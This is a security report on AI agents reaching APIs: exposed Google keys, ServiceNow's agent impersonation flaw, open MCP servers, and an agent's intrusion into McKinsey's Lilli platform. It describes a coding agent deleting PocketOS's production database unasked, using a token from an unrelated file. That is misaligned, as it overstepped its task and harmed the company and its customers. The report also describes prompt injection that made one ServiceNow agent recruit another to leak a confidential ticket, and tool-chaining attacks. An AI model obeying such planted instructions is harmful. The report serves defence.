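Google's API keys came to allow more access in a similar way. For more than a decade, Google told developers that they could put keys for services such as Maps in public web pages, where the keys mainly identified which project to bill. Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that when someone switched on the API for Gemini, Google's AI model, existing keys in the same project could start to work for Gemini too, without any warning from Google. A stranger could copy a key from a company's website and use it to read files the company had uploaded to Gemini, or to run up the company's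 bill.

Leon's team at Truffle Security found 2,863 such keys in an archive of public web pages from November 2025. Some belonged to Google, including one that had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Google first said the behaviour was intended, then accepted it as a bug and began blocking exposed keys from Gemini. Unlike ServiceNow's shared secret, these keys were harmless when developers published them, so a review at that time would have found nothing wrong. Companies need to recheck their old keys and connections when they add an AI feature to the same platform.

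### Whether this was an ordinary authentication bug

Snyk's *ServiceNow's Virtual Agent Vulnerability Shows Why AI Security Needs Traditional AppSec Foundations* (2026) argues that the causes were not specific to AI. Programmers have long known not to ship one password to every customer or accept an email address as proof of identity. In Snyk's view, the agent only amplified these mistakes. Snyk sells tools that look for such mistakes, but it is right about the causes. A separate secret for each customer and a real identity check would have stopped Costello at the start. A filter for prompt injection would have been little use, because he didn't have to trick the model and could send the agent a plain request that appeared to come from an administrator.

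ServiceNow has also had serious flaws that didn't involve agents. In June 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that outsiders had queried tables in some customers' systems through an endpoint that didn't require a login. They may have been security researchers or customers running their own tests, according to The National CIO Review's *ServiceNow Responds to Security Issue After Unauthenticated Access Reports*. In August, ServiceNow disclosed four more flaws, three of them critical. Techzine's *ServiceNow patches four vulnerabilities in the Now Platform and AI Platform* describes code and database injection, which can let an outsider change data without using an agent.

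AppOmni nevertheless calls BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date". It has a commercial interest in that claim, since on 19 November 2025, between Costello's report and its publication, AppOmni (2025) launched a paid product to protect ServiceNow's agents. In the official record, MITRE (2026), ServiceNow uses more restrained wording, saying that an outsider could impersonate a user and do what that user was entitled to do, though the flaw still scores 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

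In the same record, ServiceNow classified the flaw as "execution with unnecessary privileges" rather than as failed authentication. That fits Costello's attack, in which a weak identity check led to full control because a powerful agent was available. If ServiceNow had fixed only the login, anyone who later got past it, perhaps with a stolen password, could still have used the agent to create administrators.

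### Agents that other agents can call

Agents on the same platform can also start each other. In earlier research, AppOmni found that ServiceNow's agents did this by default. When a company published several agents to the same chatbot, ServiceNow put them in one team and let each find the others.

Costello used an account with few rights to file a ticket containing planted instructions. An administrator then asked a harmless agent, which could read and summarise tickets, to categorise the ticket. The agent followed the planted instructions and recruited the Record Management agent, which copied text from a confidential ticket into Costello's. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test. ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation.

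The categorising agent could trigger the actions of every agent it could recruit, including changes to records, which a list of its own tools would not have shown. A company therefore has to review the team of agents as a whole. Descriptions of individual agents can also be misleading. AppOmni's article on this research described the Record Management agent as working only on tables of tasks, such as tickets, but in BodySnatcher the same agent created a user account.

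AppOmni recommends a separate team of agents for each kind of job, and supervised mode for tools that change records or send email. Supervision is more useful here than it was in BodySnatcher, because a real administrator is in the conversation and can refuse. A company should also check that nobody has turned on a system setting that overrides supervision. The setting is off by default, but when it is on, an agent with one autonomous tool runs all its tools without asking.

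Since December 2025, outside agents have had an official way to call ServiceNow's agents. A ServiceNow employee who posts as warren_chan explains that an administrator has to allow outside access in general and then make each agent discoverable. The caller signs in with OAuth or an API key tied to a service account, an account for software rather than a person. These sign-in methods are far safer than a secret shared by all customers. In recent versions, however, anyone can read the description of an agent's abilities without logging in, unless the customer changes a setting.

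Shinde, also of ServiceNow, showed in April 2026 how to give outside callers access, without writing code, to a pre-installed agent that finds duplicate help articles. Its service account has two roles for managing those articles, plus the technical roles the connection needs. Every outside call has the same rights, no matter who requested it. Salesforce rules out such shared accounts. A ServiceNow customer can reduce the problem by creating a separate account for each outside agent, with only the roles its task needs.

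Other vendors are opening their agents in similar ways. Workday, which makes HR software, lets registered outside assistants such as Microsoft Copilot call its Self-Service Agent for an authorised user. Zenity Labs describes a setting in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies use to build agents, that shares parts of an agent, including its tools, with all other agents in the same environment. The setting is on by default for new agents, according to eSecurity Planet's *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors*. An employee who builds an agent to send official emails could therefore unintentionally let colleagues' agents send them too.

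### The fixes and AppOmni's advice

ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the Record Management agent from customers' systems. On 30 October, it updated most of the systems it hosts, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. Customers who run ServiceNow on their own servers had to install the update themselves. The earliest fixed versions are 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API. The Stack reported that ServiceNow told Costello it had held back the public CVE entry until January to give these customers time to update.

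AppOmni wrote that cloud customers needed to do nothing, but the official record mentions hosted customers with "unique configurations" who received the update separately. Those customers should check their versions.

AppOmni also warns that companies may have the same weaknesses in integrations they built themselves. It recommends multi-factor authentication (MFA), such as a code from an app on the user's phone, whenever a connection links an outside identity to a ServiceNow account. This would have stopped the impersonation. The script that links the accounts has to carry out the check, so changing the account-linking setting alone isn't enough. MFA works well for an employee chatting in Slack, but an outside agent working overnight has nobody to enter the code, so it needs its own account and credentials.

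AppOmni's second recommendation is to review agents before they go into production. ServiceNow's AI Control Tower can require a designated "AI steward" to approve them. A company that reviewed only the agents it had built would have missed the Record Management agent, which came with the software. Customers also had little outside evidence to rely on. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted survey of agent products, found no published safety evaluations or third-party testing for ServiceNow's agents.

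The case most directly supports AppOmni's advice to retire unused agents. The hidden topic could start only active agents, so a company that had switched off the Record Management agent would have blocked the attack as Costello demonstrated it. An attacker could still have impersonated employees and looked for another agent to use. Costello told The Stack that customers' hands are "quite tied" when a vendor's own agent has a flaw, but they can switch off an agent themselves.

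AI Control Tower flags agents that nobody has used for more than 90 days, which is a long time to leave a powerful example agent running if nobody asked for it. It would be safer to switch off all pre-installed agents at setup, then turn on each one when a team needs it and someone has checked its tools.

Companies also need a way to detect impersonation after an attack. Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs don't show whether someone impersonated the user, so after an attack like his they would list the administrator as the user. He suggests comparing the network address in the transaction logs with the one the administrator normally uses, and looking for new accounts with outside email addresses. ServiceNow also keeps a table of the tasks its agents carry out, including the text of requests from other platforms. An investigator who finds a request there for a new administrator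 account can ask the person listed whether they made it.

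## The PocketOS database deletion through Railway's API

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was working for PocketOS, and no attacker was involved. It called an ordinary API belonging to Railway, the company that hosted the database, using a token it had found in a file.

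The date comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI systems. Several reports give the wrong date. For example, Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday, and the same article puts the incident one day after 23 April.

### What the agent did

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, posted his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the day after the deletion. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, the environment where developers test changes away from real customers, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It looked for a Railway token to do this and found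 one in a file unrelated to the job. It then sent a single web request, and the production volume was deleted nine seconds later.

The request called `volumeDelete` and identified the volume only by its ID, a long string of letters and digits, without specifying an environment. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from its instance in a particular environment, and `volumeDelete` takes the volume's ID. If the agent assumed it was deleting something in staging, nothing in the request would have indicated otherwise.

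When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but a model's explanation of an earlier action is a plausible account that may not match what led to the action. This one is at least consistent with the request, and Railway agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete anything.

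On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings made since then from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

### Three faults in the interface

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service, but it also permitted every other operation in the API. It was the broadest of several kinds of token, according to Railway's published reply, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane's description of all Railway tokens as "effectively root", meaning that they have unlimited power, is therefore too strong. But the narrower tokens that Railway issues for scripts limit only where the holder can act, not what the holder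 can do there.

| Type of token | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account (the one the agent found) | Everything its owner can reach | Yes |
| Workspace | Every project in one workspace | Yes, if PocketOS's product was in that workspace |
| Project, issued for production | One environment | Apparently yes |
| Project, issued for staging | One environment | No |
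| OAuth, for outside applications | What the user selects, at viewer, member or admin level | Not at viewer level |

A narrower token might therefore not have saved the database. The live product's domains belong to its production environment, so a script that manages them needs a production token, which would apparently have allowed the deletion too. Customers had already asked Railway for read-only tokens, one of them specifically for use with AI agents, in a forum thread started by mariocodesforfun. Tokens inherit their owner's access, so a partial workaround, mentioned in a reply there, is to create a second user with a lesser role and issue the token from that account.

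The API also deleted volumes immediately, while Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects, kept a deleted volume for 48 hours and emailed a link to restore it. Railway's support staff knew about this difference. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgres volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong production volume through the same API operation. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to the dashboard and that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

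The third fault was that deleting the volume also removed its backups. Railway's *Backups* lists this as a limitation: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Crane argues that such copies are not really backups, since they fail in the accident a customer most needs them for. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable", and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups off-site. Crane could use neither during the crisis. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

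### How responsibility divides

Abdelwahab's main defence is that the request carried a valid token, so the API processed it as it would one from a CI pipeline, the automated system that tests and releases a company's code. Such systems depend on an API that carries out authorised requests without manual confirmation. Requiring a person to type the volume's name, as Crane demands, would have broken scripts that legitimately delete temporary volumes overnight.

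That defence is a reasonable argument against requiring confirmation, but not against delaying deletion. A script gets the same success message whether Railway erases the volume immediately or two days later. Railway already had the delay in its dashboard and could have added it to the API with little trouble for anyone. It also knew that a customer had lost data because there was no delay. Abdelwahab blames a "legacy endpoint", but Railway documented the operation publicly and warned that it was permanent.

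The agent plainly acted wrongly. Nobody had told it to delete anything, it used a credential meant for another purpose, and it could have stopped to ask. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems. Neither those guardrails nor the safety rules he had written for the project stopped the call. The agent later quoted only one rule about destructive commands, which concerned git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, and didn't mention web requests. A command filter would have had to inspect the request's contents to detect the deletion. When Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported the recovery, its writer had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

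PocketOS had left a powerful, long-lived token where an agent could read it, and had no recent copy of its database outside Railway. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. This is believable, because Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice of scope obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. However, the documentation did include the warning about backups.

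The agent caused the deletion, and the stored token made it possible, but Railway is mostly responsible for how severe it was. Another customer had already suffered a permanent loss after a mistaken call to Railway's API, and said they had made the call themselves. A better-behaved agent would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS that Friday, but a careless script or tired engineer with the same token could have done the same damage later.

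### Recovery and the 48-hour delay

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS got all of it back, but doesn't explain how. Railway had told antjanlaban that such a deletion was permanent, so other customers had little reason to expect the same result.

By 1 May, Railway had extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, according to *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). Abdelwahab adds that the deletion of backups is now delayed too. The delay would not have prevented the agent from deleting the volume, and PocketOS would probably still have had an outage, but Crane, who contacted Railway within ten minutes, could have ended it that afternoon. The agent deleted the volume on a Friday afternoon, so the 48 hours would have run out on Sunday, and a company that shuts for the weekend might not have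 noticed in time.

The new safeguard also covers only deletion. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported replacing a production volume in May and was told that deleted volumes have the grace period but wiped ones don't. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, denseflux described asking an agent to install a second program next to a live application. The agent gave the new program the address of the production database instead of an empty one, and the program overwrote the customer's data. Nobody had called a delete operation, so there was no deletion to undo, and the customer's cheaper plan didn't include backups. Railway replied that it doesn't restore data after actions of this kind.

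The API's success message can also mislead, because it doesn't mention the 48 hours. In August, meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* seeing the message, finding the volume still listed, and running the deletion several more times. An agent that also concluded the deletion had failed might try something more destructive, such as wiping the volume.

For these cases a company needs a copy that no operation on the volume can change or delete. Railway's guide to Postgres, a widely used database program, recommends logical dumps, which export the database's contents to a separate file. A dump protects against an agent only if the agent has no credential for the place where the company keeps the file.

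### Token limits since April

A token limited to managing domains would have prevented the loss, because Railway would have refused the agent's request. Abdelwahab promised only to make it clearer what each token can access. As of December 2026, Railway's *Public API* still lists the same three kinds of token for scripts, none of which restricts operations. It recommends account tokens, the broadest kind, for personal scripts and local development. A developer who follows this advice puts that token on the machine where a coding agent is most likely to run.

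Railway has made it easier to find some of these tokens. Until November, only the person who had created a workspace token could see or revoke it. Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026) announced that workspace administrators could now do both, and that the audit log would record when tokens are created and revoked. The change helps a company clear out forgotten workspace tokens, but the agent at PocketOS used an account token. Railway's *Access groups* advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to an administrator's access, because it reaches every project even where the company has restricted its staff.

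Supabase, which hosts databases for application developers, has gone further. In October it released tokens that give read or read-write access separately for each capability, such as databases, storage or logins, according to Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026). Supabase's MCP server now checks those limits on every call. However, signing in to Supabase's command-line program through a browser still creates a token for the whole account, so a developer can have both a limited token and an unlimited one on the same laptop.

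### The hosted MCP server

Abdelwahab also recommended Railway's hosted MCP server, which Railway had announced on 23 April, the day before the incident. Cody De Arkland's *Better Rails for Agents* described the server as having seven tools, none of which directly deleted a volume. A user signs in through a browser and selects the projects an application may reach. The application then receives a short-lived token, which is not stored in a file on disk.

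If PocketOS had used only this server and kept no other token within the agent's reach, the agent couldn't have made the call it did. But connecting the server doesn't remove a token already in a file, so an agent that found no suitable tool on the server could still search the disk and call the API, as this one did. Abdelwahab's assurance that a fixed set of tools makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is true of the server at most, and even there it needs qualifying. Of the seven tools, `railway-agent` passes a plain-language request to Railway's own agent, which can prepare destructive changes for review, and `accept-deploy` puts prepared changes into effect. An outside agent could apparently use the first to prepare the removal of a database and the second to carry it out, unless the user's application asked for confirmation first.

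De Arkland wanted to reduce the server's seven tools, but Railway now lists about 60, including ones that delete a backup or restore a database to an earlier state. Railway marks destructive tools and relies on the user's application to ask for confirmation, which many applications can't do. Railway also provides a local version of the server, with a tool named `remove_volume`. That version shows a preview first and acts only when the call includes `confirm: true`, but the model can set that value itself.

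Railway also changed the credentials in September, when it introduced a connection that reuses the developer's existing command-line login (*Changelog #0306*, 2026). This is now the default. It keeps tokens out of the editor's settings, but the login is still on the developer's machine, where an agent with a terminal can run Railway's command-line program as that developer. The browser sign-in is still available and is the safer choice for a company worried about a repeat of the PocketOS deletion.

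### Why an inventory of MCP servers would miss this route

The deletion skipped the second and third of the five states set out at the start of this report. The operation existed and the token permitted it, but Railway had not published the operation to agents as a tool, and no administrator at PocketOS had enabled it for them. The agent needed only a terminal, a working token and a publicly documented API. Any API becomes agent-callable once an agent can read a credential for it, whether or not the vendor intended this.

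A security team would have missed this risk even with a complete list of PocketOS's MCP servers. Policies that treat agents differently from people, like those AWS offers, would not have helped the team identify the request as an agent's, because it went straight to the API with an ordinary token. The team would have had to search for credentials in the files each agent could open, including old scripts and settings from other projects. It would then have had to work out what each token permits, which may be far more than its creator intended.

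Theft is another reason to search for stored credentials. In October 2026, in an unrelated attack, an intruder decrypted customers' stored settings from up to about 100,000 Railway workspaces, apparently looking for keys to AI services. Railway responded by cancelling every user session and token on 21 October (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*). Any older Railway token a company finds should no longer work, but its replacement may well be in the same file. If a developer changes domains only a few times a year, the token can stay in a password manager that the agent can't open.

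## Servers and internal APIs left open to the internet

The agent at PocketOS needed a token to delete the database, but some interfaces don't require one. In 2026, researchers found thousands of MCP servers that accepted requests from anyone on the internet. Separately, a security company's AI agent got into the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey through parts of its API that required no login.

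### How Padilla found and tested servers

Nicolás Padilla, an independent security researcher, tested live MCP servers in July 2026. He gathered possible addresses from eleven sources, including code-hosting sites, package registries, directories of MCP servers and search engines for internet-connected machines. He also searched the public logs of security certificates. When a company gets a certificate for an address such as mcp.example.com, the address usually appears in these logs, so outsiders can find the server even if nobody has advertised it.

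One program sent each address the handshake that opened an MCP session at the time, and counted a server only if the reply was valid. Four runs between 15 and 24 July confirmed 640 different servers. Another program tested 414 of them, partly by calling their tools with harmless inputs. Padilla checked the likely flaws by hand and reported 68 to the servers' maintainers. When he wrote the paper, he had published 19 and was keeping the other 49 confidential to give maintainers time to fix them.

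The three flaws he describes in detail would be familiar to any web developer. One server let a search term alter the command it sent to its database. Another would fetch any address a caller supplied, including an internal one where a cloud machine can get its credentials. The third copied callers' text into the instructions for its AI model. The maintainers have fixed all three.

### What the 91.8% figure measures

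Padilla found that 380 of the 414 servers, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth. He later calls this the rate of "unauthenticated servers", but some of the 380 used a fixed token or an API key instead. These can keep strangers out, although he often found tokens that were blank or easy to guess.

The way he chose servers also raised the figure. He tested only servers that completed the handshake without a login, which excluded any with a strict OAuth set-up. Suppose 40 of 100 online servers demand an OAuth login before they reply, and 55 of the other 60 don't use OAuth. Testing only those 60 would put the share without OAuth at 92%, when the true share is 55%.

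Padilla reports that in the run of 21 July, 106 of 464 servers (23%) had tools that anyone could call without a credential.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a more representative sample because it includes servers that asked for a login. Of 7,973 live servers, 40.55% had no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. About 70% lacked OAuth, well below Padilla's 91.8%.

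Zhou and colleagues still found a higher share of servers with no login than Padilla's 23%. The two studies may have defined an open server differently. Padilla counted servers whose tools would run without a credential, while Zhou and colleagues used an automated probe of how each server answered. A server that shows its list of tools to anyone but requires a key to run them could count as open in their study and closed in his. Taking the two results together, it seems fair to estimate that between a quarter and two-fifths of the reachable servers have no login.

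OAuth does not guarantee security either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in the login process of each. They had to leave out 316 servers behind strict company access controls, so the result probably excludes the best-protected ones.

### Why the counts differ so much

Censys, a company that scans the internet, began looking for MCP services in April 2026. Its *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 on 28 April, four days after the scans began, and over 21,000 by 6 May. Most of that rise probably came from the scanner finding services that were already online. Bitsight put the number of exposed servers without access controls at roughly 1,000 in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). The companies' methods differ too much for these figures to show a growth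 rate.

OX Security, which sells security software, started from public directories instead. In The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), its researcher describes 15,465 servers listed in them. The company looked at where the servers run, but its results don't cover whether they require a login.

| Study | What it counted | Number | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla | Servers that completed an open handshake | 640 | Servers that demand a login first |
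| Zhou and colleagues | Live servers, with or without a login | 7,973 | Servers that two search engines had not indexed |
| Censys | Services that answered without a login | 12,520, later over 21,000 | Servers that demand a login first |
| OX Security, in The Hacker News | Entries in public directories | 15,465, on 5,095 hostnames | Servers nobody has listed |
| Zha and colleagues | Servers' published source code | 10,121 | How owners set up their live servers |

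Censys could list a server's tools only if the server didn't ask for a login, so its total counts only those servers and doesn't show what share of all servers they make up. None of the studies covers servers inside company networks, which outsiders can't reach.

### What a stranger could do with an open server

Censys grouped the servers by the names of their tools. It classed 1,056 services as offering direct access to databases and 687 as offering control of a system, for example by running commands. About 90 servers had a tool whose name clearly referred to running commands, such as run_command. One server appeared to be somebody's laptop, with tools for running commands and reading the clipboard.

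Padilla reports 687 tools that offer shell commands (direct commands to the operating system) with no access control. This figure calls for caution because it is identical to Censys's count of system-control services, although Padilla was counting individual tools on a much smaller set of servers. He doesn't explain the match. He also links his "critical" rating to shell access without a login, but gave it to at most 41 servers in any run. Unless the servers changed a great deal between runs, 687 tools would mean a dozen or more on each of those servers.

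Both figures come from what servers advertise. Censys did not run any of the tools, and warns that many may be unfinished or need a personal token to work. Some servers are decoys. One named "prod-corp-mcp-server" displayed what looked like API keys for 18 machines, and Censys concluded that it was most likely a trap for attackers or a made-up test.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one was a company's customer-records system. The owner had meant it for internal use and left out the login by mistake, so anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

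### Servers that disappear and addresses that change hands

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer responded on 24 July. He attributes this to developers' laptops going offline, test systems shutting down after use, and free hosting restarting. Some of these servers may only have been slow to respond that day.

A server's short life limits the time an attacker has, but it also makes the server easy to miss for a security team that scans once a quarter. A developer can put a server online on Monday, expose customer data through it, and delete it on Thursday without it ever entering an inventory. The dangerous servers seem to last longer. Only 9 of the 41 (22%) that Padilla had rated critical were gone after three days. He suggests this is because people depend on them for real work. The numbers are small, and a server that vanished may have moved to a new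 address with the same flaw.

A server that disappears creates a different risk for companies whose agents still call its address. OX found that 2.3% of the hostnames in the directories no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The new owner would receive every request those agents sent to the address and could send back any text. The company running the agents would not find this risk by searching for open servers of its own.

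OX also tested what a hostile server could obtain. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026), an account of OX's report, describes a server that first asked Anthropic's coding agent for a harmless file. The user chose to always allow such requests, and the server then obtained a file of secrets without the user being asked again. OX used Haiku 3.5, an old and small model, but the permission would work the same way with a newer one. Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour, and that a model's ability to spot malicious content was not a security boundary.

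OX's most quoted figure, that 15.6% of the hostnames run outside the United States, is weaker because its relevance depends on where a company must keep its data. It matters to a company whose rules keep data in the United States, but a French company might have a problem with the other 84.4% instead.

### Flaws that remain behind a login

A login only controls who can call a server. The search tool that Padilla found would have been just as unsafe if callers had needed an account, and so would the combinations of tools that Zha and colleagues looked for in "Agent Smith" (revised November 2026).

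In one of the researchers' examples, a server has one tool that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones, and another that writes files. A caller can write a blocked command into a file and then have the server run the file. In a second example, one browser tool opens an attacker's page, another clicks the page's upload button, and a third uploads a private file. The makers of a widely used browser server first told the researchers that this attack was outside the scope of their security policy, but about two weeks later they changed how the server handles uploads.

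An attacker can call an open server's tools in the right order without involving a model, whereas on a protected server they would have to steer an agent that already has access.

Zha and colleagues read source code from 2025 and didn't contact live servers, so their 27,123 reports are leads to check. In a sample of 100 servers, they confirmed 124 of 150 reports and found working combinations on nine servers. The main uncertainty is about large servers, because those with 50 or more tools produced 31% of the reported combinations in the full collection but none in the sample. Railway's server, with about 60 tools, is that large.

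Other scanners are much less accurate. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) found that existing scanners flag 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts the team checked by hand were real. In *Hunt Them All*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser scanned more than 19,000 code repositories and judged 4.1% of the vulnerabilities identified by AI to be exploitable. Claims that nearly every MCP server is vulnerable usually rest on alerts like these that nobody has checked. A company that buys a scanner also has to pay people to sort through its output, or the few serious findings will get lost.

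### How an agent got into McKinsey's AI platform

McKinsey's staff use Lilli, an internal platform launched in 2023, to search the firm's research, analyse documents and chat with an AI model. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a start-up that sells security tests run by AI agents, directed its own agent at McKinsey, giving it only a domain name. Most of the details come from CodeWall's account, *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*.

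According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, an AI agent found public documentation for over 200 API endpoints, the addresses at which an API accepts requests. Most required a login, but 22 didn't. One of those 22 saved staff's searches in a database. Its code handled the search text safely but let another part of the request alter the database command. The agent noticed this from the error messages and refined its requests over fifteen attempts until it received live data. Within two hours it could read and change the entire production database.

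CodeWall lists what was within the agent's reach:

| Type of data | Amount, according to CodeWall |
|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million |
| Files | 728,000 |
| User accounts | 57,000 |
| Passages from McKinsey's research library | 3.68 million |
| Sets of AI instructions and settings | 95 |

CodeWall told McKinsey on 1 March. By the end of the next day, McKinsey had closed the open endpoints, taken a development system offline and blocked public access to the documentation.

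A McKinsey spokesperson told The Stack that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found "no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by CodeWall or any other unauthorised party. CodeWall's account can also be true, because it describes what its agent could have read. Software can count the messages in a database without displaying them, and CodeWall says its agent opened only as much as it needed to prove the flaw.

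The statement covers client data but not the employee records that CodeWall says it saw, and its strength depends on what McKinsey's logs recorded while the endpoints were open. D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that outsiders can't confirm CodeWall's totals because it didn't publish its exact requests. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, says McKinsey's security team read and amended the article before it appeared, which makes gross exaggeration less likely.

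### An ordinary API flaw with a larger effect

The 22 endpoints belonged to the ordinary web API behind a chat application and were not tools that McKinsey had published for agents. CodeWall's agent found and called them as a human intruder would have, without anyone tricking Lilli's model or steering an employee's agent.

D'Angelo, a co-founder of Promptfoo, which makes tests for AI applications, therefore calls the case a failure of API security. He is right about the cause, because the mistakes were ordinary ones, as at ServiceNow. He adds that the AI system increased the possible damage. Lilli's instructions were in the same database as everything else, so an intruder with write access could have changed how Lilli answered every consultant, for example by removing its safety rules or altering its advice. CodeWall, which did not try this, says it could have done so with a single request.

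CodeWall also claims that such a change leaves no trace in the logs, but that depends on whether the company has its database record changes to the table that holds the instructions. D'Angelo recommends treating the instructions as governed configuration, which in practice would mean that someone has to review each change before it takes effect.

### How cheaply an agent can search

Price told The Stack that the break-in took two hours and $20 worth of AI use. He said McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years, and that ZAP, a widely used scanner, didn't find it either.

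The $20 figure understates the total cost because it leaves out building the agent and any targets where it failed, and CodeWall has a product to sell. The claim that no human was involved covers only the attack itself, because Price had asked a model to pick prominent organisations that publish rules for security researchers. Even so, at $20 an attempt, an attacker could afford to fail at a hundred companies for each success.

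A simple script could have found the 22 open endpoints by trying all 200 without a login. The agent's contribution was to recognise that an odd error message was worth investigating, and then to investigate it. A skilled tester can do that too, but few companies would pay one to spend hours on every forgotten address. Companies have often tacitly assumed that old, unused endpoints were safe because nobody would bother to look at them.

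Attackers have also begun to look for MCP servers. In the autumn of 2025, the security company GreyNoise ran decoy servers, one with a deliberately exposed key, and saw no attacks aimed at MCP, according to mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025). By the following July, however, a small web host that had never run an MCP server was receiving correctly formed MCP handshakes. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) reports handshakes from 49 different network addresses in 14 days of the host's logs.

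Some of those visitors may have been researchers, because Censys sends similar handshakes. The logs are also not enough to tell whether an AI agent or a plain script sent a request. But the host also received requests for the files where AI coding assistants store their passwords and tokens, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for those. A company should assume that someone will find an open server within days of it going online.

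### Langflow and a login that admitted everyone

IBM publishes Langflow, a program for building AI agents and automated workflows with little code. On 28 October 2026, IBM disclosed four flaws in every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, attackers could exploit two of them without an account, and both scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. One let attackers bypass the login, and the other let them run code on the server. IBM offered no workaround, so customers had to install version 1.13.0.

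The login flaw came from a convenience feature in Langflow that, by default, signed visitors in automatically and gave anonymous ones top-level administrator powers (Trent, 2026, *MCP as the New Attack Surface*). Earlier fixes had made the login tokens expire sooner but hadn't stopped Langflow from issuing them. An inventory that recorded only whether Langflow had a login would have listed it as protected.

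*Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) had already reported attacks on 1 September through a different flaw that also needed no login. The August advisory covered in Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) included a flaw in A2A, Langflow's interface for other agents. Strangers could exploit it only if the owner had switched A2A on and published an agent without a login. Customers who updated in November need to update again, because version 1.13.0 has another flaw, which callers with an account can exploit and which IBM fixed in 1.13.1 (Intruder, *CVE-2026-127067*, 2026).

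### Finding open interfaces first

A company can use the same methods to check itself. It can search the certificate logs for its own names, send an MCP request to every address it owns from outside its network, and call each documented endpoint without logging in. At McKinsey, calling the documented endpoints would have taken about 200 requests. Some endpoints, such as the sign-in page, have to be open, so someone who knows the system should decide which servers and endpoints were left open by mistake.

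Because servers come and go within days, the check works best as part of putting a server online, with frequent scans to catch any that were missed. Hiding the documentation, as McKinsey did, slows an intruder but leaves the endpoints at the same addresses. An agent can often work out those addresses from the code a web page sends to the browser.

MCP was originally designed for programs on one machine, and Padilla says the standard starter kit still produces a server with no login. He would rather change that default so that developers have to switch the login off deliberately. He also wants hosting companies to warn customers who publish a command-running tool without a login. Until then, a company can get much of the benefit by letting its staff publish servers only behind its own gateway, which requires a login even if the developer forgot to add one. The gateway can't protect a server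 that a developer puts on a personal hosting account, so the outside scans have to look for the company's name and data there as well.

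## How MCP decides who may call a server

MCP makes authorisation optional, so many of the open servers that Padilla and Zhou's team found complied with the standard even though they ran their tools for any caller. Companies that restrict a server on the web should follow MCP's access rules, which build on OAuth. The rules don't cover servers that run on the user's own machine, which take their credentials from the computer's settings. A coding agent with a terminal may be able to read those credentials too.

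### Five versions since November 2024

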